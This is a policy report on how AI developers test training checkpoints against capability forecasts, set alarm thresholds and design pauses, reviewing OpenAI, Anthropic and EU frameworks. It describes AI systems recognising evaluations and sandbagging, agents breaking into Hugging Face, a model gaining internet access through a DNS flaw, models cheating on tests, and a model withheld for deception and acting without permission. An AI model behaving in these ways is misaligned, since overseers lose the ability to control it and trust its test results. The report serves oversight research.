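With a sixfold buffer, a developer that tests at every doubling has a threefold margin when the warning comes. Testing at fourfold intervals leaves a margin of 1.5, and testing at sixfold intervals leaves none. The buffer therefore has to exceed the interval by enough to leave time for a response. If a warning comes on day 40 of a steady run and the margin is 1.5, the model reaches the dangerous level on day 60. Even if the tests work as planned, a developer that needs a month to strengthen its safeguards would have to pause the run.

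This calculation assumes that capability grows smoothly with compute. Suppose a model makes an unexpected jump worth a factor $j$ in effective compute. The developer gets its warning in time only if

$$b \ge k \times j.$$

With a sixfold buffer and fourfold intervals, a jump equivalent to a doubling is enough to break the rule, because 4 × 2 = 8, which is more than 6. The first warning would come when the model was already a third past the dangerous level. A model's risk can change completely within one interval, and no fixed interval rules this out. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the beta, raised a related worry about OpenAI's policy of learning from each release. He thought the company might fail to anticipate what was coming in the most dangerous situations, when something discontinuous happens.

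Comparing each result with a forecast would reveal some of these jumps sooner. If the model had begun to improve faster than forecast before the earlier test, its score on that test would have been above the forecast range but below the warning level, and the developer would have learned of the problem one testing interval sooner. If the entire jump happened between two tests, only more frequent testing would have caught it sooner.

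The buffer also has to allow for better elicitation. In version 2, OpenAI accepts that any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the LessWrong forum, objects that the tests are meant to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI could get one by adding a conservative allowance for better elicitation. OpenAI did not mention a buffer in version 2, but in the Frontier Governance Framework it promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. As an example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This precaution applies once the test results are in and does not address the gap between tests.

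### Why compute intervals suit RL badly

Compute intervals made most sense when nearly all of a model's capability came from pre-training. If a company uses a fifth as much compute for RL as for pre-training, RL raises the model's total compute by a factor of 1.2, far short of the doubling that would trigger a test under OpenAI's old rule. The model in the invented RL example given earlier could make its entire rise from 20 to 52 per cent within one interval.

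Converting RL into effective compute doesn't solve the problem. The usual conversion estimates how much ordinary pre-training would have reached the same loss, but RL can make a model much better at tasks without a matching change in its loss on text. The developer could instead estimate how much pre-training would have reached the same test score, but to do that it would have to run the same test it was trying to schedule.

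Counting RL compute separately works better. In the same invented example, tests at successive doublings of RL compute around the midpoint would give scores of 28, 40 and 52 per cent, and the developer could compare each 12-point gain with its forecast. Calendar time or development stage could also trigger tests, and outsiders can understand these triggers without knowing how the company counts compute.

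Measuring effective compute requires judgement even in pre-training. Suppose a run uses 1.5 times the raw compute of the last one, and the developer must test whenever effective compute doubles. If the developer estimates that its methods are 1.4 times as efficient, effective compute has risen 2.1-fold and a test is due. If it estimates 1.3 times, the rise is 1.95-fold and no test is due. A developer could easily make an error of this size honestly, and one in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

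### What happened to the intervals

Anthropic kept its fourfold interval when it revised its policy in October 2024, but it narrowed the measure to effective compute in the domains relevant to each risk. It also replaced testing every three months with a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had accumulated. It said the shorter period had led to rushed, lower-quality elicitation. This is a fair point, because a hurried test that misses an ability can be worse than a later one that finds it. But the company could also have kept a quick test every three months and added the thorough one.

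In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold aim with an intention to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It revised the framework again in September 2025 and April 2026.

OpenAI dropped the twofold interval in version 2. The change log lists twelve key changes, including one as minor as giving less priority to safety drills, but omits this one. OpenAI also notes in version 2 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. That may well be why OpenAI no longer trusted compute as a trigger, but a model that gains ability faster per unit of training needs testing more often during training, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't replace compute with another regular trigger.

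Version 2 still provides for some testing before release. In the introduction, OpenAI commits to measuring capabilities "during development" as well as before deployment, but its commitment is narrower where it defines which models the framework covers. If OpenAI judges from its forecasts and its analysis of possible harms that a model could pose a severe risk during development, it will choose one checkpoint it considers appropriate and treat that checkpoint as covered.

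The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, brought back regular triggers. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models agree to run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, and to describe and justify those points in their frameworks. The Code's examples include elapsed time, training compute and stage of development, but each company chooses its own trigger points, so one could test every two weeks and another only at the end of each stage.

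OpenAI uses this freedom very loosely in its Frontier Governance Framework, where it says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests at suitable trigger points. Its two examples of trigger points are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The first comes after training, and the second requires OpenAI to suspect a change before it runs the test that would reveal one. OpenAI does not set a testing interval in compute, time or training steps.

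The scope is also narrow. OpenAI applies the processes in this document to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Its wider risk assessment "may" take place during development, so a model halfway through its first training run would mostly fall outside the published commitments. The document is a public summary of a fuller framework that OpenAI maintains for the Code. That framework may contain more precise triggers, but those would be commitments to regulators rather than to the public.

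### Forecasts

In its Preparedness Framework (Beta), OpenAI argued that forecasting was needed because some protections, such as security against theft of a dangerous model, require "adequate lead time" to build. It therefore gave its Preparedness team the job of forecasting changes in risk levels and studying how dangerous capabilities grow with scale. The team would report its forecasts and test results monthly to an internal Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.

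OpenAI committed to act on these forecasts by preparing for a capability before any model had shown it. If it forecast that a model would reach High risk, it had to have stronger security ready by the time the model got there. If it forecast Critical risk, it had to have enough mitigation ready by the time the model reached that level to bring the remaining risk back to High.

In version 2, forecasts instead help to decide whether OpenAI applies the framework to a checkpoint at all, so the commitment is weakest when a forecast is too low. OpenAI may then skip the test that would have exposed the error, and might discover the model's real ability only in the tests before deployment. A commitment to test some checkpoints regardless of the forecast would remove this problem. A forecast that is too high is less serious, because it only leads to an unnecessary test and a small delay.

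The LessWrong post is right that the beta handled forecasting better than version 2, but slightly harsh in saying that version 2 hardly mentions it. OpenAI still requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical capability, and it undertakes to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. The Safety Advisory Group can also recommend investments that it expects upcoming models to need. But version 2 doesn't require anyone to produce forecasts on a schedule, state a range or record how past forecasts turned out, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI will have made a forecast of Critical capability at all.

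Anthropic's October 2024 revision was more specific about what to forecast. In each full assessment, the company would estimate how likely further training and elicitation were to change the test results before the next round. A safety buffer depends on this forecast. If a model scores 30 points below the warning level and Anthropic expects it to gain 10 points before the next test, the interval between tests is probably short enough. If Anthropic expects a gain of 10 points but 35 is plausible, it should test sooner. A developer can also forecast the amount of compute at which a model would cross a threshold, and schedule its tests just before that point.

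Under the EU Code, signatories divide each major risk into tiers of capability or harm, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and signatories have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. This creates a written prediction that regulators can later check, which none of OpenAI's own frameworks requires.

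Such a forecast helps regulators see how much time they have, but it is too coarse for monitoring a run. Suppose a company predicts that it will exceed its current tier between June and December 2027. A checkpoint tested in February could be far stronger than the company's engineers expected and still be inside that tier, so the company would have no reason to report an error in the forecast. The company could also exceed the tier within the predicted dates despite having badly misjudged two or three models.

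OpenAI's forecasts under the Code could also become uninformative about cyber offence, the ability in which its models are most dangerous, unless it adds a higher tier. The third and highest tier for cyber offence in its Frontier Governance Framework has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold in version 2. OpenAI has rated Astra Critical, so Astra seems to belong in the highest tier already, which leaves no higher one for the next forecast to refer to.

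### Comparison with the forecast

OpenAI comes closest to promising a comparison in version 2's list of covered deployments. The last item covers updates to existing models, and smaller models distilled from them (trained to imitate a larger one), with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This implies a comparison, because an increase can only be unexpected relative to a prior expectation. The clause is useful because OpenAI would normally apply no extra safety measures to such models if the original had not crossed a High threshold.

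OpenAI's commitment falls well short of monitoring a run. OpenAI doesn't commit to writing down what it expects, or to saying how large an increase must be to count as unexpected. The clause covers models the company is preparing to deploy, not checkpoints in training. If an increase is unexpected, OpenAI applies its ordinary tests but doesn't have to find out why the forecast was wrong.

Version 2 also provides for a comparison that is easy to confuse with this one. For each automated test, OpenAI sets in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests a model may have reached a dangerous level. Setting the threshold beforehand is good practice because it stops the company from changing it after seeing the result. However, comparing a score with this threshold doesn't show whether the model did better than expected. Suppose OpenAI forecast that a model would score 40 to 50 per cent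 on a test with an indicative threshold of 70, and the model scored 65. Although the score would be far above the forecast, the Safety Advisory Group could conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action.

One provision of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could be used to compare a model's measured capability with a prediction. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk, it will document its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. One such condition could be that the model scores above a stated range at the next test. OpenAI would then have recorded a prediction and made its permission to continue depend on it. The published text does not require OpenAI to use the provision this way.

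None of the three texts gives a reason for omitting the comparison. The most charitable explanation is that forecasts of test scores are still poor, so a strict rule would produce many false alarms. A company might also fear that a record of its forecasts would reveal its research methods or embarrass it. To deal with false alarms, a company should use wide forecast ranges and a modest first response, such as repeating the test. If it fears disclosure, it should still keep a record, but a confidential one.

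### Action

OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework includes a hypothetical scenario in which a new forecast leads the company to stop a training run. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting the company's models. Using it, the team now forecasts that a model due to finish training within six months will reach Critical risk in cybersecurity. The team asks for an urgent review, and the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has enough mitigation in place, and strengthens its security against theft. After that, the team tests the model every month.

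The scenario is close to the practice this report describes, since OpenAI learns that its earlier estimate was too low, revises it, and acts before the dangerous model exists. However, OpenAI learns this from a better prompt rather than from a checkpoint that exceeded its forecast. OpenAI also described pausing deployment or development as a last resort. Its general rule allowed work that improves safety to continue during a halt, which is sensible because researchers may need to train a model further to make it safer.

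Under Version 2's blunter rule, OpenAI will halt development of any model that reaches Critical capability in a tracked category until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard in April 2025, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When it confirmed the rating two weeks later, it set out the required safeguards in a post and cited the 2025 framework.

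OpenAI had apparently not published a rewritten framework by the start of December. It had expected to write the rules before building the model, but the model came first. Version 2 may allow this, because it doesn't require OpenAI to specify the new standard in any particular place. Still, a standard written while the model is awaiting release protects less than one written a year earlier, because the company knows exactly which requirements would delay the release.

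OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) contains some of the new rules. The company now divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. These requirements are firmer than anything in the Frontier Governance Framework about what must happen before employees use a model. But training belongs to the research stage, so a review between stages doesn't interrupt a run. For training, the post mainly emphasizes isolation from the internet, monitoring, and evidence that the model behaves as intended. These measures all concern what the model does or could reach, not whether it is more capable than expected.

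In August, OpenAI described what happens when its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The teams therefore have to justify continuing. A similar rule for capability could allow more time. For example, the run would stop if a checkpoint's score stayed above its forecast range when the team repeated the test and nobody could explain the result within a week.

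### Pledges and competitors

Anthropic made the boldest promise to act. In the first version of its policy, it promised to pause training if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. It withdrew this commitment in February 2026 with version 3 of the policy, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections.

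The argument has some force, but a pledge to pause is most valuable in this situation. A company with a comfortable lead can pause at little risk and hardly needs to bind itself in advance, while one in a close race will be tempted to carry on. If its competitors know it has reserved the right to continue, they also have less reason to hold back. The argument is weaker against short pauses, as noted earlier, yet Anthropic gave up the whole pledge.

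OpenAI had addressed the same problem in April 2025. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clause but doesn't trust OpenAI to keep the last condition. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's withdrawal because it requires evidence about a particular release, not just a belief that competitors will carry on.

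Both companies have since slowed down, though no pledge clearly required them to. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training, and that no incident had prompted the delay. These decisions weaken the claim that competition makes pausing impossible, but the companies remain free to end delays they chose themselves.

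Anthropic now assesses significant algorithmic advances for safety before using them in training. It has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. The wait could be quite valuable if Anthropic used it to compare the finished model with its forecast, because a surprise would come to light before the model helped design its successor. As reported, though, the rule requires only the wait, not a particular result from the model.

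Amodei and OpenAI both want shared rules so that caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage. Mathur describes Amodei's proposed law as requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a frontier model, and allowing regulators to block training if they judged the risk unacceptable. InfoCom notes that OpenAI doesn't say how anyone would enforce the capability thresholds it proposes. Assessing risks before training requires an assumption about how capable the model will become. If the law required companies to state that assumption as a range of scores, regulators could ask for the checkpoint results and see whether the model had stayed within that range.

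## How monitoring works during a run

Companies publish very little about how they compare a checkpoint with a forecast, or whether they do it. But a developer can assemble the procedure from steps that companies already take separately. The hard part is deciding how far a result must differ from the forecast before anyone acts on it. The worked example below uses invented numbers.

### From forecast to response

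Before the run begins, the developer writes down a forecast score for each test at each planned checkpoint, with a standard error based on the errors in its past forecasts. It also records the version of the test, the tools the model will have, the number of attempts at each task and the rule for raising an alarm. A team that settled these details after seeing the scores could explain away almost any result, so someone outside the team should hold a dated copy. In 2023, the UK government likewise recommended that developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards for each threshold, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

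Suppose one test has 200 hacking tasks. The developer expects the halfway checkpoint to solve 40 per cent of them, with a standard error of 5 points, and the finished model to solve 60 per cent. A model that solves 70 per cent would need stronger safeguards.

The developer plans to test ten checkpoints, five before RL and five during it, with no more than two weeks between tests. Spacing the checkpoints by compute alone would leave a long gap at the end of the run and place very few in RL. The developer first gives each checkpoint the same short round of fine-tuning, so that even a raw model can follow instructions. Software then runs and scores 20 tests on it.

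The halfway checkpoint solves 116 of the 200 hacking tasks, or 58 per cent, so the forecast error is 18 points. Some of that could be luck, because another 200 tasks would have given a slightly different score. The sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

or 3.5 points. If this is independent of the forecast's own error of 5 points, the two combine to give

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 6.1, \qquad \frac{58-40}{6.1} \approx 3.0.$$

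The result is therefore 3.0 standard errors above the forecast. (Without rounding it is 2.96, so a rule that demanded three full standard errors would narrowly miss it. One more solved task would have been enough.)

The simple rule given earlier for recognising a jump sets the alarm between two and three combined standard errors above the central forecast. If the forecast range extends two standard errors each way, its top is 50 per cent, and adding two sampling errors puts the alarm at 57 per cent. This allows in full for both a bad forecast and a lucky test, which seldom happen together. Using two combined standard errors instead would put the alarm at 52.2 per cent. Either rule is defensible if the developer chooses it before the run.

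The developer then retests the checkpoint, ideally on 200 fresh tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose it solves 57 per cent of these. Its score over all 400 tasks is then 57.5 per cent, and the combined standard error falls to 5.6 points, so the result is 3.1 standard errors above the forecast. The evidence that the checkpoint exceeds the forecast is now stronger, even though its score is slightly lower. If it had solved only 44 per cent of the fresh tasks, its average would have been 51 per cent, about two standard errors above the forecast. The developer should also check for ordinary explanations, such as test answers in the training data or a change in the test software.

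A retest shows whether the forecast was wrong, but not how dangerous the model is, because a limited test doesn't bring out everything a model can do. To measure the danger, the developer needs specialists, better tools and more attempts at each task. OpenAI tested Astra with both automated tests and expert assessments, in which the model attacked a hardened browser and operating system. The developer should compare the score from these fuller tests with the danger threshold rather than the forecast, because the forecast assumed the limited set-up.

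If the finished model also beats its forecast by 17.5 points, it will score 77.5 per cent, well above the level at which the developer needs stronger safeguards. The developer should restrict access to the checkpoints at once, test more often, and start preparing the safeguards it hadn't expected to need. It should pause the run if those safeguards won't be ready in time, or if the specialists find that the model is already dangerous.

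### How strict the alarm should be

Running twenty tests at each of ten checkpoints gives 200 comparisons between a result and its forecast. If the forecasts are sound and the errors follow a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of results will land more than two standard errors above the forecast, and about 0.13 per cent will land more than three above it. The developer can therefore expect about 5 false alarms per run with a threshold of two standard errors and about 0.3 with a threshold of three. If the comparisons are independent, the higher threshold still produces at least one false alarm in roughly a quarter of runs.

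Forecast errors at different checkpoints won't be fully independent. A forecast that was too low at one checkpoint will probably be too low at the next. This bunches false alarms together, so that many runs have none and a few have a dozen, but it doesn't change the expected number.

The strict rule prevents a lot of wasted work, but it also misses many models that are stronger than forecast. In the hacking test, it raises an alarm only if the model scores above 58.2 per cent. The table shows how often each rule would catch a model stronger than forecast in one test of 200 tasks.

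| Model's true score (forecast: 40%) | Two-error rule catches it | Three-error rule catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 47% | 4% |
| 58% | 95% | 47% |
| 64% | over 99% | 95% |

The strict rule would miss a real gain of 12 points 24 times out of 25. Only a better forecast would fix this, because even with unlimited test tasks, the forecast's own error would keep the strict alarm at 55 per cent.

The strict rule can also miss a moderate gain that appears in many tests. Suppose five hacking tests each come out 1.5 standard errors above forecast, too little to raise an alarm under either rule. If the errors were independent, the combined result would be 3.4 standard errors above forecast, enough to raise an alarm even under the strict rule. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined result would be only 1.9. To pool tests this way, a developer needs to know how its past errors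 were correlated, which takes records from several runs.

All these figures assume that the developer knows how accurate its forecasts are. If their true standard error is 8 points instead of 5, the two-error rule gives about 16 false alarms per run and the three-error rule nearly 4, even though nothing is wrong with the tests.

Updating the forecast during the run improves its accuracy but creates another way to miss a jump. Suppose each checkpoint beats its forecast by 6 points, about one standard error, and the developer raises all later forecasts by the same amount. No checkpoint triggers an alarm, yet after five checkpoints the model is 30 points above the original forecast. The developer should keep the original forecast and compare every checkpoint with both the original and the updated one.

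A sensible compromise is to match the response to the size of the gap between predicted and measured capability. At two standard errors, the developer would retest the model while training continues, which takes little effort even if it happens five times a run. If the gap is at least three standard errors after the retest, the developer would begin full elicitation and senior staff would decide whether to pause training. For the most dangerous abilities, the developer might begin full elicitation at two standard errors.

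### Why a checkpoint's score can mislead

The arithmetic treats a score as the model's ability plus some noise, but unfinished models are hard to test well. If the halfway checkpoint could solve 58 per cent of the hacking tasks with good elicitation but solves 43 per cent with the low-effort set-up, the forecast error is 3 points, and no reasonable rule would flag it.

If test scores always understated ability by the same amount, this would do little harm, because a forecast fitted to scores from the same set-up already includes the shortfall. A change in the shortfall can be misleading. A checkpoint's score can jump because it has just learned to answer in the required format, even if its underlying skill has barely improved. Safety training can lower scores without reducing ability, because the model refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed hacking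 requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that tested only the refusing versions could see hacking scores fall while hacking ability rose. OpenAI reported Astra's results with the wider access it planned to give defenders, which avoids part of this problem.

Tests can also become too easy. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With the error sizes in the worked example, even a perfect score can't trigger the strict rule once the forecast passes about 83 per cent. A good forecaster would narrow the forecast range near the top of the scale, but a perfect score still gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

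OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, meaning that the training data might have included material related to the test, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Replacing the test was the right decision, and Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. But 20 tasks are very few for monitoring. With one attempt at each, the sampling error near the middle of the scale would be 11 points, and the model would have to beat its forecast by 37 points to trigger the strict rule. A replacement test also has no record of earlier forecasts, so a developer should have one ready before scores on the old test approach the maximum.

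A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test and real-world transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a score, but it would allow a model that had some reason to look weak to underperform when tested.

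Detecting deliberate underperformance is difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained some models to underperform, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. A little training on correct answers brought out the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less for monitoring, because the developer wants to know what the model can do. A short round of fine-tuning before each important test helps show that, whether a low score comes from deliberate underperformance or from too little training on the task.

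OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set blocking thresholds for that rate, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the rate were high, a score inside the forecast range would no longer be very reassuring, though this wouldn't prove that the scores were too low.

### What companies disclose

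Testing checkpoints is already normal practice. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports tests of dangerous capabilities on six versions of the model, from an early one with little fine-tuning to the released version. OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5, from the same month, mentions automated tests throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes automated and human evaluations during and after training.

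None of these three documents compares a forecast with a result. They show that a company tested an early version, but not whether the score surprised anyone. OpenAI's 1 September post on Astra also lacks this comparison.

The nearest public example of this kind of monitoring is still OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, which published forecasts of loss and programming scores alongside the results. Those forecasts were for the finished model, and neither measure was of a dangerous capability. Anthropic's 2026 system cards estimate whether progress is speeding up, but they don't show what the company had predicted for a particular model. Anthropic did share forecasts with METR privately.

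### Watching what a model does

*Capability monitoring* means testing a model on set tasks to find out what it can do. *Behaviour monitoring* means checking its actions, as it trains or works, for things it wasn't allowed to do, such as reaching the internet or getting round a safeguard. Companies have said far more about behaviour monitoring.

The system OpenAI described in its August post begins with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The system adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it monitors. Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated such monitoring on the internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, and did not apply it to every run in which a model could use tools.

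A more capable model can misbehave less than a weaker one. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test with very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. This is good evidence that models with stronger hacking skills need not behave worse, though a model that recognised the opportunity as a trap would also have passed.

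OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to press on with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Even an accurate capability forecast would not have revealed either problem.

Ordinary tests of behaviour can miss failures too. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, an OpenAI post of 20 July 2026, reports that the company let some employees use a model built for very long tasks, and that the model failed in ways pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access.

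The two kinds of monitoring are connected because OpenAI uses a model's capability to decide how closely to watch it. OpenAI requires its new monitoring system for all RL training and evaluations with tools once a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it concluded on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. A model that passed Sol's level unnoticed during a run could therefore be training without the required monitoring. OpenAI's post doesn't explain how it decides when an unfinished model has reached that level. It could use a forecast with regular checkpoint tests, or monitor every large run from the start.

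### What made companies slow down in 2026

Several slowdowns in 2026 had different causes, and only some of them followed from tests of what a model could do.

| What the company did | What prompted it | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused RL training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face intrusion, with Astra's test results as a further reason for caution | Mainly an incident |
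| OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules, from 7 August | Astra's results in cyber tests | Capability result |
| OpenAI held its largest planned RL run until 28 August | The intrusion and Astra's results | Both |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September | An agent got round a network restriction | Incident |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Deception and overstepping in tests | Behaviour test |
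| Anthropic moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January | A higher safety standard | Precaution |

OpenAI's pause of Astra work is the clearest response to a capability result, because the company acted on preliminary cyber tests. It may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). But a danger threshold triggered the pause, and none of the announcements in the table mentions a forecast error.

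OpenAI's explanations of the two-week RL pause differ slightly. On 18 August, it cited both the intrusion and the evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency. On 1 September, it said it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, after the intrusion to harden its systems. During the pause, OpenAI isolated networks and expanded monitoring, which supports the later account because these are the obvious repairs after a break-in. They would also be reasonable preparations for a stronger hacker, so it's hard to separate the two causes completely.

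While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI did smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment (whether the model acts as intended). This resembles using small runs to forecast a large run's capability, except that the forecast is of behaviour. The smaller runs were a sensible precaution, but OpenAI has published no scaling law for behaviour. Good behaviour in a small run may be weak evidence of how a much larger one will turn out, particularly if bad behaviour needs skills that the smaller model lacks. When OpenAI restarted the large run, it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

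The September pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model in training exploited a weakness in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Capability monitoring might have helped indirectly by showing how strong the sandbox (the isolated environment around the model) had to be, but it would not have found the faulty setting.

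ITHome reports that OpenAI now has a "Control Room" that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project to build its own switch. Deciding to pause takes longer. Under the August rules, the monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 to establish that it is false, so a harmful run could continue for about an hour. The September guidelines recommend automatically pausing the affected run after a priority alert, according to The Indian Express. The time saved would hardly matter for a capability alarm, because a retest takes much longer than an hour.

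### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI published those guidelines on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

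Applying safety cases to training is a significant step beyond applying them to deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them in terms of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counts training as development. Unlike a finished aircraft, which stays much the same between inspections, a model in training changes every day, so an argument based on this week's checkpoint may not apply to next week's.

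A capability forecast could fill that gap. Suppose a safety case claims that a sandbox will contain the model. OpenAI's guidelines recommend having checkpoints from frontier runs attack the sandbox, which tests the sandbox against the current model. To continue training for another month, the developer also has to assume how strong the model will become. It could write that assumption into the safety case as a range of scores. If a later checkpoint scored above the range, the permission to continue would lapse until someone reviewed the case.

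The guidelines, as reported, come close to this but don't require it. thezvi summarizes them as covering environments and grading, alignment tests, containment and monitoring. Before a run, staff would write down how it might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve that document. Developers would also keep the ability to pause the run or roll it back to an earlier checkpoint. He considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that completing it would amount to a real safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt reveals what the model was trying to do without causing harm.

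The guidelines cover only RL training, and the stage reviews that OpenAI described in November don't interrupt a run. During training, however, the company evaluates how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. Both exercises show whether the safeguards work on the models OpenAI already has, but the company would also need a forecast to tell how long the safeguards will keep working.

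### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has slowed down at an earlier point, before pre-training, with a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. Mathur reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and better protect its model parameters. It has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

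Delaying a run before it starts avoids some of the problems of interrupting one. There is no half-trained model to steal, and the company can plan other work for the chips. However, the company has to decide based on what it expects the model to be able to do, and Anthropic has not published a forecast with the delay.

Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to allow more testing and stronger monitoring, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. Research and development continue on a smaller scale. Anthropic may extend the delay if the safety work hasn't produced proper results by January, but neither report specifies what results are required.

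## Who outside the company can check

Nearly everything the public knows about how companies monitor training comes from the companies themselves. To check that a developer kept a promise to monitor a run against a forecast, an outsider would have to establish that the developer made the forecast before the run, tested on schedule, reported all the results, and responded as promised. Each of these needs different evidence, and as of December 2026 no law clearly requires a company to hand over all of it.

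### What would settle each claim

A dated copy of the forecast given to an outsider before the run would prove that the company wrote it in advance. A file on the company's servers is weaker evidence because staff could have edited it later. The outsider also needs to know that there was only one forecast. A company that wrote five, each for a different ten-point range between 20 and 70 per cent, could produce whichever one turned out to be right.

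To check whether tests took place on time, an outsider needs the training log as well as the test results, because skipped tests leave no results. The log gives the date and the compute used at each checkpoint, so anyone who knows the schedule can work out when each test was due. If the schedule depends on effective compute, the outsider also needs the company's estimate of how efficient its methods are.

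Full reporting is harder to verify, because a company can mislead people with true numbers. Suppose a checkpoint can solve 60 per cent of a certain kind of task, and the company tests it five times, with 100 new tasks each time. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the lowest of the five will average about 54 per cent. If the company publishes only that score, the model will typically look about six points weaker than it is. An outsider could detect this with the logs of every attempt, including abandoned ones. Rerunning the test on the saved checkpoint would be better, because it could also expose altered scores or poor elicitation. But the outsider would need access to the model, preferably a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and enough computing power to test it properly.

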